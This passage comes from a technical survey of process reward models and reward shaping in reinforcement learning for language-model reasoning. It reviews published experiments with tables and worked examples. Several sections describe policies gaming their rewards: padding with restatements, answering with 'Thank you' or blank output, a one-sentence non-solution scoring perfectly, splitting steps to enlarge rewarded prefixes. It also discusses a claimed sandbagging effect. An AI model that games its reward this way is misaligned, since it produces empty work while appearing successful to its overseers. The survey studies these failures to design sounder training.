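| Total | 2.875 | −0.375 | 0.50 |
| Total with ten more restatements | 7.875 | −0.375 | 0.50 |

Delta's total is always the score of the first step, because every other score appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + … + (s_K₋₂ − s_K₋₁) + s_K₋₁ = s₁

The whole solution therefore earns s₁ plus the outcome reward. The sum telescopes as it does in potential-based shaping, where the remaining term is the potential of the problem, which the policy can't influence. But the policy writes the step that s₁ scores, so Delta can change which policy is best.

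Suppose a correct answer is worth 5. One opening scores 0.95 and leads to the right answer half the time, for an expected total of 0.95 + 2.50 = 3.45. Another scores 0.40 and succeeds 60% of the time, for an expected total of 0.40 + 3.00 = 3.40. Delta favours the first opening, although it succeeds less often. The loss of accuracy is limited because first-step scores differ by at most 1, which is equivalent to 20 percentage points of accuracy under these weights.

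PPO credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards. Under Delta, the rewards from step k onwards add up to sₖ plus the outcome, because the scores of later steps cancel out. The −sₖ that would cancel sₖ is in the previous step's reward, which PPO doesn't count towards step k.

| Reward | Greedy accuracy | Accuracy with random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome alone | 30.58% | 27.05% |
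| Outcome and PRM with Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Outcome and PRM with Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Outcome and PRM with both | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Both repairs prevented the collapse, but together they beat the outcome reward by only about one point on either measure, which could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues found an effect in the same direction on nearly every measure in six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The strongest of these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, improved only from 83.30% to 83.38% on MATH over all of training.

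### The lowest score instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, traced the problem to a mismatch between how PRMs are used in search and in training. Developers choosing among solutions often judge each one by its lowest step score, but the standard training algorithms add the scores up. The paper's method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too. It gives the lowest score to every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one, and nothing to later steps.

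To fit this into existing training code, PURE replaces each score with a weighted version and lets the algorithm sum as usual:

sᵢ* = sᵢ · exp(−sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−sⱼ/T)

Low scores get most of the weight, and as T approaches zero, the sum approaches the minimum. In the counting problem, the minimum is 0.125. With T = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the weighted scores add up to 0.14. Ten more restatements raise this to 0.21, a far smaller gain than the 5 they add under a plain sum. However, the minimum can't reward the correction in step 4, because the steps after the miscount don't affect it.

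Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K. Using it to choose among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem gave the right answer 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for majority voting. But when they used the sum of its scores as the reward, the policy collapsed at training step 25. The PRM scored planning steps higher than calculation steps, so the policy learned to plan without solving the problems. By training step 80, the policy's average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

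With the minimum, training remained stable for much longer. The next table gives average accuracy on the same benchmarks. In the last column, answers were available for a tenth of the 8,000 training problems, and the PRM scored all 8,000.

| Base model | Before training | Outcome reward | PRM with minimum | PRM and 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
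| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |

*Stop Summation* reports an average of 49.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with only the PRM, but the five scores average 48.3%, the same as with outcome rewards. The PRM therefore worked roughly as well as checking answers against a key, and it reached the same accuracy on MATH500 in about 30% of the training steps. Combining the PRM with outcome rewards did better for all three models, though 4.5 of the 5 points gained by the largest mathematics model come from solving nine more problems on one small competition set. All the scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't reflect the later decline of the PRM-only runs.

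In every PRM-only run, the policy eventually learned another way to earn reward. In the run Cheng and colleagues plot, this happened at step 270. The PRM's reward rose while accuracy dropped sharply, and the policy began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for such a step can't reflect that no solution follows. Mixing in the verified answers prevented this.

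### Fluent solutions and empty ones

A bounded reward still depends on the scorer's accuracy. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using only a PRM's score as the reward. In one run, the reward was the last step's score from a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM from Skywork, and it rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. In the other run, the reward was the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. It reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. Neither reward adds up step scores, so padding solutions with extra steps can't explain the failures.

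The policy trained against Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM ended up giving the same response to every problem, a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. The PRM didn't penalize this sentence because it contains no error. The same PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, but every solution in that benchmark at least attempts the problem, so the score doesn't measure whether a PRM can detect that a solution is missing.

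The policy trained on Skywork's PRM wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out how much of its reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had a language model reword its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The policy had scored 0.246 before training, so rewording removed 43% of the gain. In a separate test of Skywork's larger PRM, rewording had hardly changed the scores of ordinary solutions, which suggests that training had found phrases the PRM scores especially highly. The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording, but the policy's accuracy was so low that this part can't have come mainly from correct reasoning either.

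Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these PRMs detect fluent mathematical writing more than valid logic. However, their policy almost never solved AIME problems, so it had few ways to raise its score except through style or by avoiding the problem. Cheng and colleagues trained stronger policies on easier problems, and these improved for a long time before they began to exploit the PRM. Tiwari and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that PRM scores can become almost unrelated to accuracy, but it doesn't show how soon this happens in a typical run.

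### Letting the answer key decide when the scores count

If a scorer makes mistakes, a developer can restrict it to cases where those mistakes do the least harm. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both correct and wrong solutions. It switches to a PRM only when every solution fails, because GRPO would then have no signal. Each step then receives the sum of its own score and all later scores in the solution, normalized by the mean and standard deviation of these sums across the group.

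Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with and without this gate, using the step scores in two ways. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the individual results.

| Form of the PRM reward | PRM scores alone | PRM only when all solutions fail |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the step scores, one number per solution | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Normalized sums of later scores (VeriGate) | 21.7% | 27.8% |

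GRPO on outcome rewards averaged 24.8% and Dr. GRPO 26.6%. The gate accounts for most of the difference within the table, since even the crude product performs acceptably with it. VeriGate beats GRPO by 3.0 points on the smaller model and by about 1.6 points on a 7-billion-parameter model. *VeriGate* reports gains of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative improvements. The smaller model's largest relative improvement was on one competition set, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%.

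The PRM still has considerable influence despite the gate. The smaller model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH problems before training and on 39.9% after one epoch of GRPO. On those problems, nothing checks the PRM's scores. Agrawal and colleagues prove that normalizing cancels any shift or rescaling that affects all the sums in a group equally, but it does not cancel the effect of padding in one solution. Ten restatements scored at 0.50 each would raise the sums of the steps before them by 5, giving that solution an advantage over the rest of the group. The main protection is that the PRM no longer controls the rewards for a problem once one solution succeeds.

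Agrawal and colleagues also checked whether the policy had overfit to one particular PRM. On a set of hard problems, a policy trained on the product of Qwen's PRM scores averaged 0.51 from that PRM but only 0.03 from *Math-Shepherd*'s. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. The first policy's large gap is good evidence that it exploited the PRM it was trained on. VeriGate's higher score from *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM did not come with more correct answers, and both policies solved fewer than 2% of these problems.

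Other developers gate in the opposite direction. *ReCode* (2025), a method for training code generation, counts the process score only if a program passes its tests:

reward = format + outcome + process score × [1 if the outcome is correct, otherwise 0]

*HaPRL* (2026) trains agents that search for visual information and multiplies the outcome by the process score, which has a similar effect. A wrong solution then gains nothing from a high process score. Groups in which every solution is correct provide no training signal under GRPO with outcome rewards alone, but now they provide a signal about which solution is better reasoned. Groups in which every solution fails still provide no signal, so this method doesn't help with the problems for which VeriGate uses a PRM. A correct solution with a low process score can also fall below its group's average reward, in which case training discourages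 it.

Both the checker and the PRM can also fail to penalize bad text when the final answer is correct. In one of Cheng and colleagues' mixed runs, with the PRM's rewards doubled, long and highly repetitive solutions with correct answers began to appear at step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365. The checker marked these solutions correct, and the PRM's training data contained nothing like them. Marking solutions wrong when a detector found repetition hardly helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

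### Rewarding a failed solution up to its first error

Training can use a PRM's scores to locate the first mistake in a solution instead of using them directly as rewards. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called VPPO. If a solution is wrong, VPPO finds the first step that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores below 0.8, a threshold chosen on ProcessBench. The tokens before that step receive a reward α of 0.5, and the tokens from that step onwards receive 0. Every token of a correct solution receives 1. VPPO then subtracts the group's average reward per token.

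Suppose two of eight solutions to the counting problem are correct, and each of the six wrong ones is sound for the first 40% of its tokens. A wrong solution averages 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the group averages 0.40. Correct solutions have an advantage of +0.60, sound beginnings of wrong solutions have +0.10, and tokens from the first error onwards have −0.40. GRPO would penalize the sound beginnings as much as the errors. If all eight solutions fail, the group averages 0.20, and the advantages are +0.30 before the first error and −0.20 from there on. The group therefore still provides a training signal.

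Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 failed solutions and found at least one sound step in 88% of them. On average, the first 34% of the steps were sound. They also had a model continue from the sound beginnings of its failed solutions to AIME 2025 questions that it had not solved in 32 attempts. For eight questions, at least one continuation succeeded. However, 32 continuations from each of 32 beginnings amount to over 1,000 further attempts per question, and the model might have solved some of these questions with that many attempts from scratch.

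A theorem in the paper suggests how large the benefit could be. In a tree of reasoning steps with H layers and few correct paths, learning from outcomes alone takes on the order of 2ᴴ/H samples, while learning from sound prefixes takes on the order of H, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 20 layers, that is about 52,000 samples versus 20. A PRM that locates the first error at the wrong step would lose some of this advantage.

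The measured gains are much smaller. Liu and colleagues compared VPPO with GRPO and with a method that mixes the average of the PRM's step scores into the outcome reward. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 solutions per problem.

| Base model | GRPO | Average step score added | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
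| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

VPPO gains 1.4 to 1.9 points and makes each training step about 10% slower. Its policies also score 2.5 to 6.6 points higher on AIME when allowed 128 attempts. Adding the average score hurts all three models, even though padding can't raise an average without limit. This suggests that the problem lies in the scores themselves rather than in summing them.

Even this narrow use of a PRM led to reward hacking. The policy numbers its own steps, and Liu and colleagues found that it split them into ever smaller ones. If a long step contains an error near its end, splitting it moves most of its text into the rewarded prefix. They therefore withheld the reward from the end of the sound prefix, for as many tokens as the problem statement contains. This greatly reduced the number of steps and improved accuracy. The length is a rule of thumb that worked best in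 their tests, and there is no reason to expect it to suit other tasks.

### Keeping the scorer up to date

A PRM that is accurate at the start of training can become inaccurate as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses this as *distribution shift*. The reward model learns from texts written by the initial policy, but during training it scores texts from a policy that moves further and further from the initial one. The paper corrects for this by retraining the reward model with *importance weights*, the ratio of a text's probability under the current policy to its probability under the initial one. A text that the current policy would write four times as often counts four times as much. Retraining every few updates significantly improved results in summarization and chat. However, weighting can't supply examples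 of behavior the initial policy never produced, such as a newly discovered trick.

In reasoning tasks, the shift is also in difficulty. Pan and colleagues point out that developers often train PRMs on easier problems than the ones they use them on. Agrawal and colleagues found that the product of Qwen's PRM scores separated correct from wrong solutions reasonably well on MATH500, but much less well on olympiad problems and on a harder training set.

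In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared a frozen scorer with one that they kept training. Their scorer judges whole solutions and sees the reference answer. On a benchmark of such judgments, it was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 79.9% for a rule-based checker that often fails to parse unusual answers. The frozen version could still be exploited, despite its benchmark accuracy and access to the answer. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct against it, the reward jumped to nearly 1 at around step 120 and accuracy began to collapse. Accuracy on MATH500 ended at 29.7%, down from 54.6% before training.

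In *Cooper*, the scorer also learns at every training step from pairs of solutions. The better solution in each pair is a current one that the rule-based checker accepts. The checker accepts only 63% of correct solutions, but 96% of those it accepts are correct. The worse solution is the same one after a language model has altered it to reach a wrong answer. With these updates, the policy reached 58.1% on MATH500, compared with 57.6% using the rule-based checker alone, so updating the scorer made it safe to use but barely more useful than the checker. The scorer's benchmark accuracy stayed close to 89.7% throughout training, so the updates seem to have closed particular loopholes without making it more accurate in general.

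*RL Tango* (2025) found a larger benefit with a generative PRM, called the verifier. Like TIPS, the verifier learns to judge steps from outcome labels alone, but it trains alongside the policy, which gets three updates for each verifier update. A solution with K steps gets 1/K for each step judged correct and −1/K for each step judged incorrect, so the total stays between −1 and 1 for any K.

After 200 policy updates, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO. It had matched GRPO's final accuracy on MATH500 after 60 updates. Counting only policy updates understates the computation the method needs, because a second model of about the same size must also be trained and write an assessment of every solution. Some benchmarks are also very small, and the increase from 10% to 20% on AIME 2025 corresponds to three problems.

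A separate experiment froze the verifier while a 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to join the last letters of a list of words. The policy made no progress for 20 updates and finished below one trained on outcomes alone. Training the policy and verifier together gave the best result. The frozen verifier's step judgments were inaccurate from the start, so this experiment shows the harm from a poor verifier more than from drift.

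Updating the two models together creates new risks. *RL Tango*'s verifier at first learned to label every solution wrong, because most of them were, until the training procedure gave more weight to the rare correct ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and an evaluator can adapt to each other so closely that both settle on the same shortcut. It recommends anchoring the evaluator to a signal from outside the training loop. *Cooper*, *RL Tango* and PRIME use an answer key for this, so they give up one of the main advantages of a learned scorer, which is that it can train a policy on problems without known answers.

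*STRIDE* (2026) describes step rewards as difficult to align with the verified outcome, and the resulting updates as unreliable, even when the verifier keeps learning. *RL Tango* limits this risk by giving the step rewards a weight of 0.1 at the start of GRPO training and reducing it to 0.001. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested such a schedule with agents that edit videos. With a fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell, and 44.1% of attempts hit a limit before they finished, compared with 0.3% under the outcome reward alone. When the weight fell to zero between updates 20 and 30, the average score on three types of task was 0.568, compared with 0.559 under the outcome reward alone. On a fourth type, the agent improved by 0.141 over its untrained version, compared with 0.050 under the outcome reward alone.

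## When shaping misleads the policy or changes nothing

Shaping with success rates measured against an answer key gives the policy no learned scorer to exploit, but the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee that it will speed up learning. The theorem also applies only when the algorithm adds up the rewards over the whole solution. Many methods that researchers call shaping break one of the theorem's conditions, some on purpose.

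### When lower variance pays for itself

In policy-gradient training, exact potential-based shaping acts as a baseline, so at best it makes the updates less noisy. GRPO's group average already removes some of that noise, and VinePPO removes more by crediting each step only with the measured change in success rate.

In the counting problem, the restatement leaves the success rate at 0.50. With the outcome reward and a baseline of 0.50, the step's weight is +0.50 or −0.50, a variance of 0.25. Measuring the change in success rate with eight rollouts on each side of the step gives a variance of 0.06, about a quarter as much. But full rollouts at seven cuts contain 28 times as many tokens as the solution. Those tokens could instead generate 28 more solutions, and averaging over all 29 would cut the variance of the update by a factor of 29.

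Counting only tokens slightly overstates the relative expense of rollouts, because training on the extra solutions also takes computation. Still, the calculation suggests that rollouts are worthwhile when solutions are short, when the samples take little computation, as with SHAPE's forced answers, or when they also serve as training data, as in SPO's tree.

Prakash and Buvanesh also ran their graph puzzle in an easy version, with three branches of length three, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training. Every method learned it, and VinePPO needed fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO. But VinePPO's rollouts made each iteration about five times slower, so it would save time only if it needed less than a fifth as many iterations.

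Lower variance can't help where every potential is zero, as on the graphs with ten branches. Prakash and Buvanesh took the values from stronger provers instead. They trained two models that solved 65% and 85% of the hard graphs and turned each into a best-of-4 prover. About half of the policy's steps then had non-zero progress with the first prover, and 60% with the second. The policy still solved nothing, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

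Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the policy. The provers may also have been too strong. If success is equally likely on every graph, the best-of-4 provers start with success rates of 98.5% and more than 99.9%. Hardly any step can then raise the success rate, so nearly all the feedback is penalties.

### Crediting each step with its own change

Several methods put the change in potential straight into the advantage of the step that caused it. In *GRPO-VPS* (2026), the advantage of segment k is

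Aₖ = (R − average R of the group) + α · ΔCₖ

where R is the outcome reward, ΔCₖ is the increase in the model's belief in the correct answer over the segment, and α is 1.2. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) adds a difference in potential in the same way. Its justification is that such a difference approximates the step's improvement in value.

If the potential is the policy's own success rate, the justification is sound because the change in potential over a step is that step's true advantage, and the average update keeps its direction. With any other potential, the policy may come to prefer a worse step. Suppose an immediate answer to the counting problem is right with probability 0.10. Opening with the plan leaves that probability at 0.10 but leads to a correct answer half the time. Opening with a rough estimate raises it to 0.30 and leads to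 a correct answer 30% of the time. The table omits the group average, which is the same for both openings.

| Opening | Success rate | Change in potential | Credit with own change only | Credit with all changes to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Rough estimate | 0.30 | +0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

In the last column, the potential drops to zero at the end, so the changes in potential add up to −0.10 for either opening. The plan therefore stays ahead by 0.20. But if each step receives only its own change in potential, the policy learns to estimate.

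Going back to the full sum would restore the guarantee, but the potential would then be only a baseline again.

### Small bonuses after group normalization

A separate problem is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which depends on the sampled solutions and the current policy. As *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out, the expected GRPO update therefore generally differs from the gradient of the original objective, so the proof that shaping leaves the average update unchanged doesn't apply to GRPO.

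The effect is largest when every attempt in a group fails. If four failed attempts earn bonuses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, normalization gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, as large as those in a group with real successes. Bonuses a tenth the size would give the same advantages.

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) observed the consequences in agents that carry out household tasks in the text simulator ALFWorld. At each step, the agent also predicts features of what it will observe next. The extra reward is λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), where Φₜ is the accuracy of that prediction and λ is 0.1. Over an episode, these rewards add up to at most 0.1, compared with 10 for completing the task. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-4B late in training, mostly from single runs.

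| Prediction reward | Normalization | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | Standard | 49.5% |
| Yes | Standard | 1.0% |
| Yes | Separate from the outcome reward | 31.2% |
| Yes | Standard, without groups in which all fail | 39.6% |
| Yes | Mean subtracted, no division | 51.6% |
| No | Mean subtracted, no division | 52.6% |

With standard normalization, the agent drifted towards situations it could predict perfectly and stayed there until it ran out of steps. λ values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all led to collapse, with advantages of similar size. Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the agent then did no better than one without the prediction reward.

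The invariance theorem doesn't strictly apply here, since the potential measures the agent's own predictions and so depends on the policy. But the same amplification could occur with a genuine potential, because the algorithm normalized the rewards of up to 200 individual steps together. It therefore used the changes at single steps rather than their small total over the episode.

Subtracting the mean from step rewards can also introduce a length bias. The process variant in *DeepSeekMath* normalizes all step rewards in a group and then, at each point in a solution, adds up the later ones. Suppose two solutions to the counting problem fail, one after 5 steps and the other after 15. Exact shaping gives each a total of −0.25, so the average over the 20 steps is −0.025. Subtracting that average from every step changes the totals to −0.125 for the short solution and +0.125 for the long one, so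 training favours the long one. If both solutions succeed, each total starts at 0.75, and the same subtraction changes them to +0.375 for the short solution and −0.375 for the long one, so training favours the short one.

*Process Advantage Signal Shaping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which summed step signals lead to longer solutions or cut exploration short, depending on their sign. To counter this, Wang, Tian and colleagues divide the sum by length. They also normalize the process, outcome and format rewards separately, and report consistent gains over GRPO in mathematics and question answering.

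*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) also normalizes the process and outcome rewards separately, then adds α times the process reward to the outcome reward. In a group with both successes and failures, a small α keeps the process reward secondary. When every attempt in a group fails, the outcome term is zero, so the process reward alone determines the direction of the update, however small α is. This may be why separate normalization did poorly in Wang's experiment.

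As another remedy, *LLM Reasoning with Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Steps* (2026) centres a PRM's bonus conditional on the outcome before the bonus enters GRPO, so that it ranks solutions without a systematic bias. Accuracy on MATH500 was 74.9%, compared with 69.7% for outcome rewards alone.

Dropping the division is simpler, but *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly seen the division stabilize training and reduce the number of samples needed. In Wang's runs without the prediction reward, removing the division did no harm.

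### Length, format and near misses

Many rewards that researchers call shaping are not derived from a potential function. A length penalty, points for the right format and partial credit for a near miss all score the finished solution. Their totals differ between solutions to the same problem, so they can change which policy is best.

Yu (2026) found in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* that a length penalty can sharply reduce accuracy even when every correct answer earns more than any wrong one. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty that grew with length up to 0.30. After 40 GRPO updates, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school-level word problems had fallen from about 71.5% to 8.0%, averaged over four runs, and its responses had shrunk to between 3 and 18 tokens.

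The damage came from groups in which every answer was wrong. Their rewards ranged from about −0.30 to −0.05, and normalization stretched this range to about ±1.4, which strongly favoured the shortest failures. Shorter answers failed more often, which produced more such groups. Reducing the maximum penalty to 0.10 didn't help. Filtering out these groups did, as did removing the division:

| Method | Word problems, 1.5B model | MATH, 7B model |
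|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8.0% | 0% |
| GRPO, dropping groups with equal shaped rewards | 4.0% | 0% |
| GRPO, dropping groups with equal outcomes | 75.4% | 64.7% |
| Dr. GRPO (no division) | 71.8% | 67.5% |

The second and third rows differ only in what the filter compares. Wrong answers of different lengths have different shaped rewards, so a filter that removes answers with equal shaped rewards keeps them. Yu confirmed this with DAPO's trainer, where final accuracy was 16.0% with the first filter and 76.3% with the second. Apart from the GRPO results on word problems, each figure comes from a single run.

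The penalty is most dangerous when problems are hard for the model. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model that already solved 91.3% of the word problems produced at most one group in 32 in which every answer was wrong.

The direction of the bonus also matters. Accuracy ended at 73.6% when Yu favoured the longest wrong answers, and at 74.5% when wrong answers earned points for the right format. Each was a single run of 40 updates, but an effect of direction makes sense because cutting a response short can remove the answer, while padding or formatting leaves it in place.

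Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*, put a bonus for long failures to use. Let s be a length score between 0 and 1 and p the share of correct solutions in the group. Their reward is

- 1 − α · s · p for a correct solution
- α · s · (1 − p) for a wrong one

The shaped reward encourages longer attempts on hard problems and shorter solutions on easy ones. With α below 0.5, every correct solution earns more than every wrong one. For Qwen3-14B, the share of AIME 2025 problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 51.5% with GRPO to 57.9%. Single-attempt accuracy improved less. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it averaged 40.6% on four benchmarks, compared with 40.4% for GRPO.

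In an experiment by Qu and colleagues, training with a plain length penalty lowered a model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 54.5% to 50.8%, while GRPO without the penalty raised it slightly.

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, found a larger benefit from a cruder bonus. They had a language model write 50 reward functions, added each to the same rewards for format and correctness, and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on word problems. Accuracy was 43.8% with the format and correctness rewards alone and 64.9% with the best addition, which counts lines of reasoning and gives its maximum of 3 points for three or more.

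Rewarding line count can encourage padding, but this bonus stops growing at three lines. The policy that Ahmadi and colleagues trained on their best combination of rewards wrote 6.5 lines on average when it was right and 5.5 when it was wrong, and its correct solutions contained more arithmetic. Padding alone is unlikely to produce that pattern. The size of the gain is less certain because they ranked the 50 candidates on the same test questions that they report. They also counted answers outside the required tags as wrong, so some of the improvement may be in formatting.

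Other candidate rewards made performance much worse. An efficiency bonus lowered the F1 score, which combines correct answers with usable formatting, to 0.059, compared with 0.609 for the fixed rewards. Training collapsed again when Ahmadi and colleagues combined five randomly chosen rewards that included this bonus.

The fixed rewards give 3 points for the exact answer, 0.9 for an answer within 10% of it, 0.5 for one within 20%, and −1.5 for other wrong answers. In the counting problem, the miscount would lead to an answer of 48 and earn 0.9, but a blind guess of 45 would earn the same. Every run included this partial credit, so the experiment doesn't show whether it helped.

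Peng, Shen and colleagues make a better case for partial credit in *Incentivizing In-depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping*. They find that many solutions to questions about long documents are largely correct and fail only at the last step, and they attribute part of the poor training results to penalizing these solutions like any other failure. This is a reason to credit the sound steps, but a numerically close answer doesn't show which steps are sound.

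A penalty can also target repeated mistakes. In *The Past Is Not Past*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) group a model's wrong solutions by their internal activations and subtract up to 0.2 from the reward, with larger penalties for mistakes that recur more often. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose over the DAPO baseline from 63.1% to 66.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 55.6% to 56.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If the penalty applies only to wrong solutions, a policy that is always right remains optimal, but the ranking of imperfect policies can change.

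### Does MRT reward recovery from self-made mistakes?

Ai and colleagues accuse MRT, the method that rewards progress between episodes of thought, of encouraging detours. They write its advantage for segment k as

Aₖ = R + α[R − Φ(sₖ)]

where Φ(sₖ) is the success rate of forced answers before the segment. If the solution succeeds, the bonus is larger when the segment started from a lower point. A model could therefore lower its own chances and then collect a bonus for recovering, which Ai and colleagues call sandbagging.

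This formula doesn't reward the detour when it is used as an advantage. If Φ is 0.50 before the miscount and 0.125 after it, the miscount's advantage includes the 0.50. The 0.125 appears only in the next segment's advantage, where it acts as a baseline because the policy can no longer change it.

The detour would increase the model's reward if an algorithm treated these terms as rewards and credited each segment with all later terms, because every low point along the way would then raise the total. The intermediate potentials don't cancel in this formula, although Ai and colleagues also state that they cancel when summed over a solution. If they did cancel, the model would gain nothing from a detour.

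Qu and colleagues' own formula rewards the change in success rate over an episode. The miscount then earns −0.375 and climbing back to 0.50 earns +0.375, for a total of zero. The formula in the accusation resembles their reinforcement learning version, whose bonus covers everything after a random stopping point. But in their objective, the previous policy writes the text before that point, so the model being trained isn't rewarded for making that text worse.

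The evidence for sandbagging is a graph that tracks, over training, how often the potential falls from one segment to the next. MRT's curve is volatile and spikes late in training, while SHAPE's declines steadily. The graph doesn't show whether recoveries follow the drops or whether the drops increase the model's reward. SHAPE penalizes drops directly, so it should have fewer of them whether or not MRT encourages them.

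Noise also contributes to the count. With eight forced answers at each boundary, a segment that leaves a success rate of 0.50 unchanged appears to lower it about 40% of the time. Solution length is also evidence against the model taking detours to collect bonuses. Detours should make solutions longer, but in Ai and colleagues' own comparison, MRT's solutions were 14–24% shorter than GRPO's.

### What SHAPE's discount gives up

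SHAPE adds a charge for length by making the discount depend on the segment. For a segment of L tokens,

γ = max( γ_min, 1 − (L / L_ref)(1 − γ_min) )

where γ_min is 0.9 and L_ref is a reference length that the developer chooses. The shaping term can be rewritten as

γΦ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ) = [Φ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ)] − (1 − γ)Φ(sₖ₊₁)

The first part measures progress and the second penalizes length. For a segment of the reference length, the penalty is 0.08 if the segment leaves the potential at 0.80 and 0.01 if it leaves it at 0.10. Long exploration is therefore barely penalized while the model is still far from an answer, but heavily penalized once it could answer.

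The intermediate potentials would cancel under a constant discount that also applied to the outcome reward. Here they leave a penalty that differs between solutions. Ai and colleagues deliberately give up policy invariance because the original objective doesn't penalize computation. They prove a weaker property, that when α is below 0.5, any correct solution receives more total reward than any wrong one, since a correct solution receives at least 1 − α and a wrong one at most α.

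Like Lin and Yang's, this guarantee compares individual solutions and doesn't show whether a policy should work longer to be right more often. Suppose a prefix has a success rate of 0.80, both for forced answers and for the policy. With α = 0.3, a check of the reference length has to raise that rate to about 0.82 for its expected advantage to exceed that of a very short segment that changes nothing, so SHAPE would discourage a check that raised it only to 0.81. If the success rate were 0.10 instead, an increase of about 0.002 would be enough.

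Yu's length penalty also ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, and training collapsed anyway. SHAPE's published formula doesn't divide the shaping term by a group's standard deviation, so it avoids that amplification. Favoring brevity doesn't seem to have hurt other abilities, since SHAPE scored 1.1 to 3.2 points higher than GRPO on science questions and programming problems outside the training data.

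Ai and colleagues require every improvement to earn a positive reward, which sets a lower limit on the discount γ. The hardest case is a rise from 7/8 to 1, which requires γ above 0.875. That limit depends on the number of forced answers. With 16 per boundary, the smallest rise to 1 would start from 15/16, and their setting of 0.9 would be too low.

The paper says that violating the limit makes collapse mathematically inevitable. Performance did collapse with γ_min = 0.7, but γ_min = 0.8 also violates the limit and lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by only 0.8 points. Small improvements near the answer do get penalized, but the limit doesn't predict when training will fail.

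## Guiding search when the answer is unknown

In training, a developer can measure a prefix's success rate by checking the answers from its rollouts against an answer key. A new problem has no answer key, so a search has to rank prefixes using a learned scorer, a test that a program can run, or agreement among samples.

Runnable tests are the most trustworthy of these but apply to the fewest steps. In the counting problem, a few lines of code would catch the miscount, but they wouldn't show whether a plan is promising. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) therefore uses a symbolic verifier to remove branches that fail its checks, then scores the rest with a learned PRM. With eight candidates from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy averaged 51.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 47.8% for the PRM alone.

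Agreement among rollouts can be scored without a test or a trained scorer, but it measures consistency rather than correctness. Suppose the problem is to count the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. Four of eight rollouts from a sound plan reach the correct answer, 47, and the other four give different wrong answers. A flawed plan that omits subtracting the multiples of 15 gives 33 + 20 = 53 every time. Agreement is 0.5 for the sound plan and 1 for the flawed one, so a search guided by agreement would favor the flawed plan.

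A learned scorer, usually a process reward model (PRM), is the most common guide for search when the answer is unknown. *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (2026) proposes using general language models instead, with no further training.

### What shaping adds to a search

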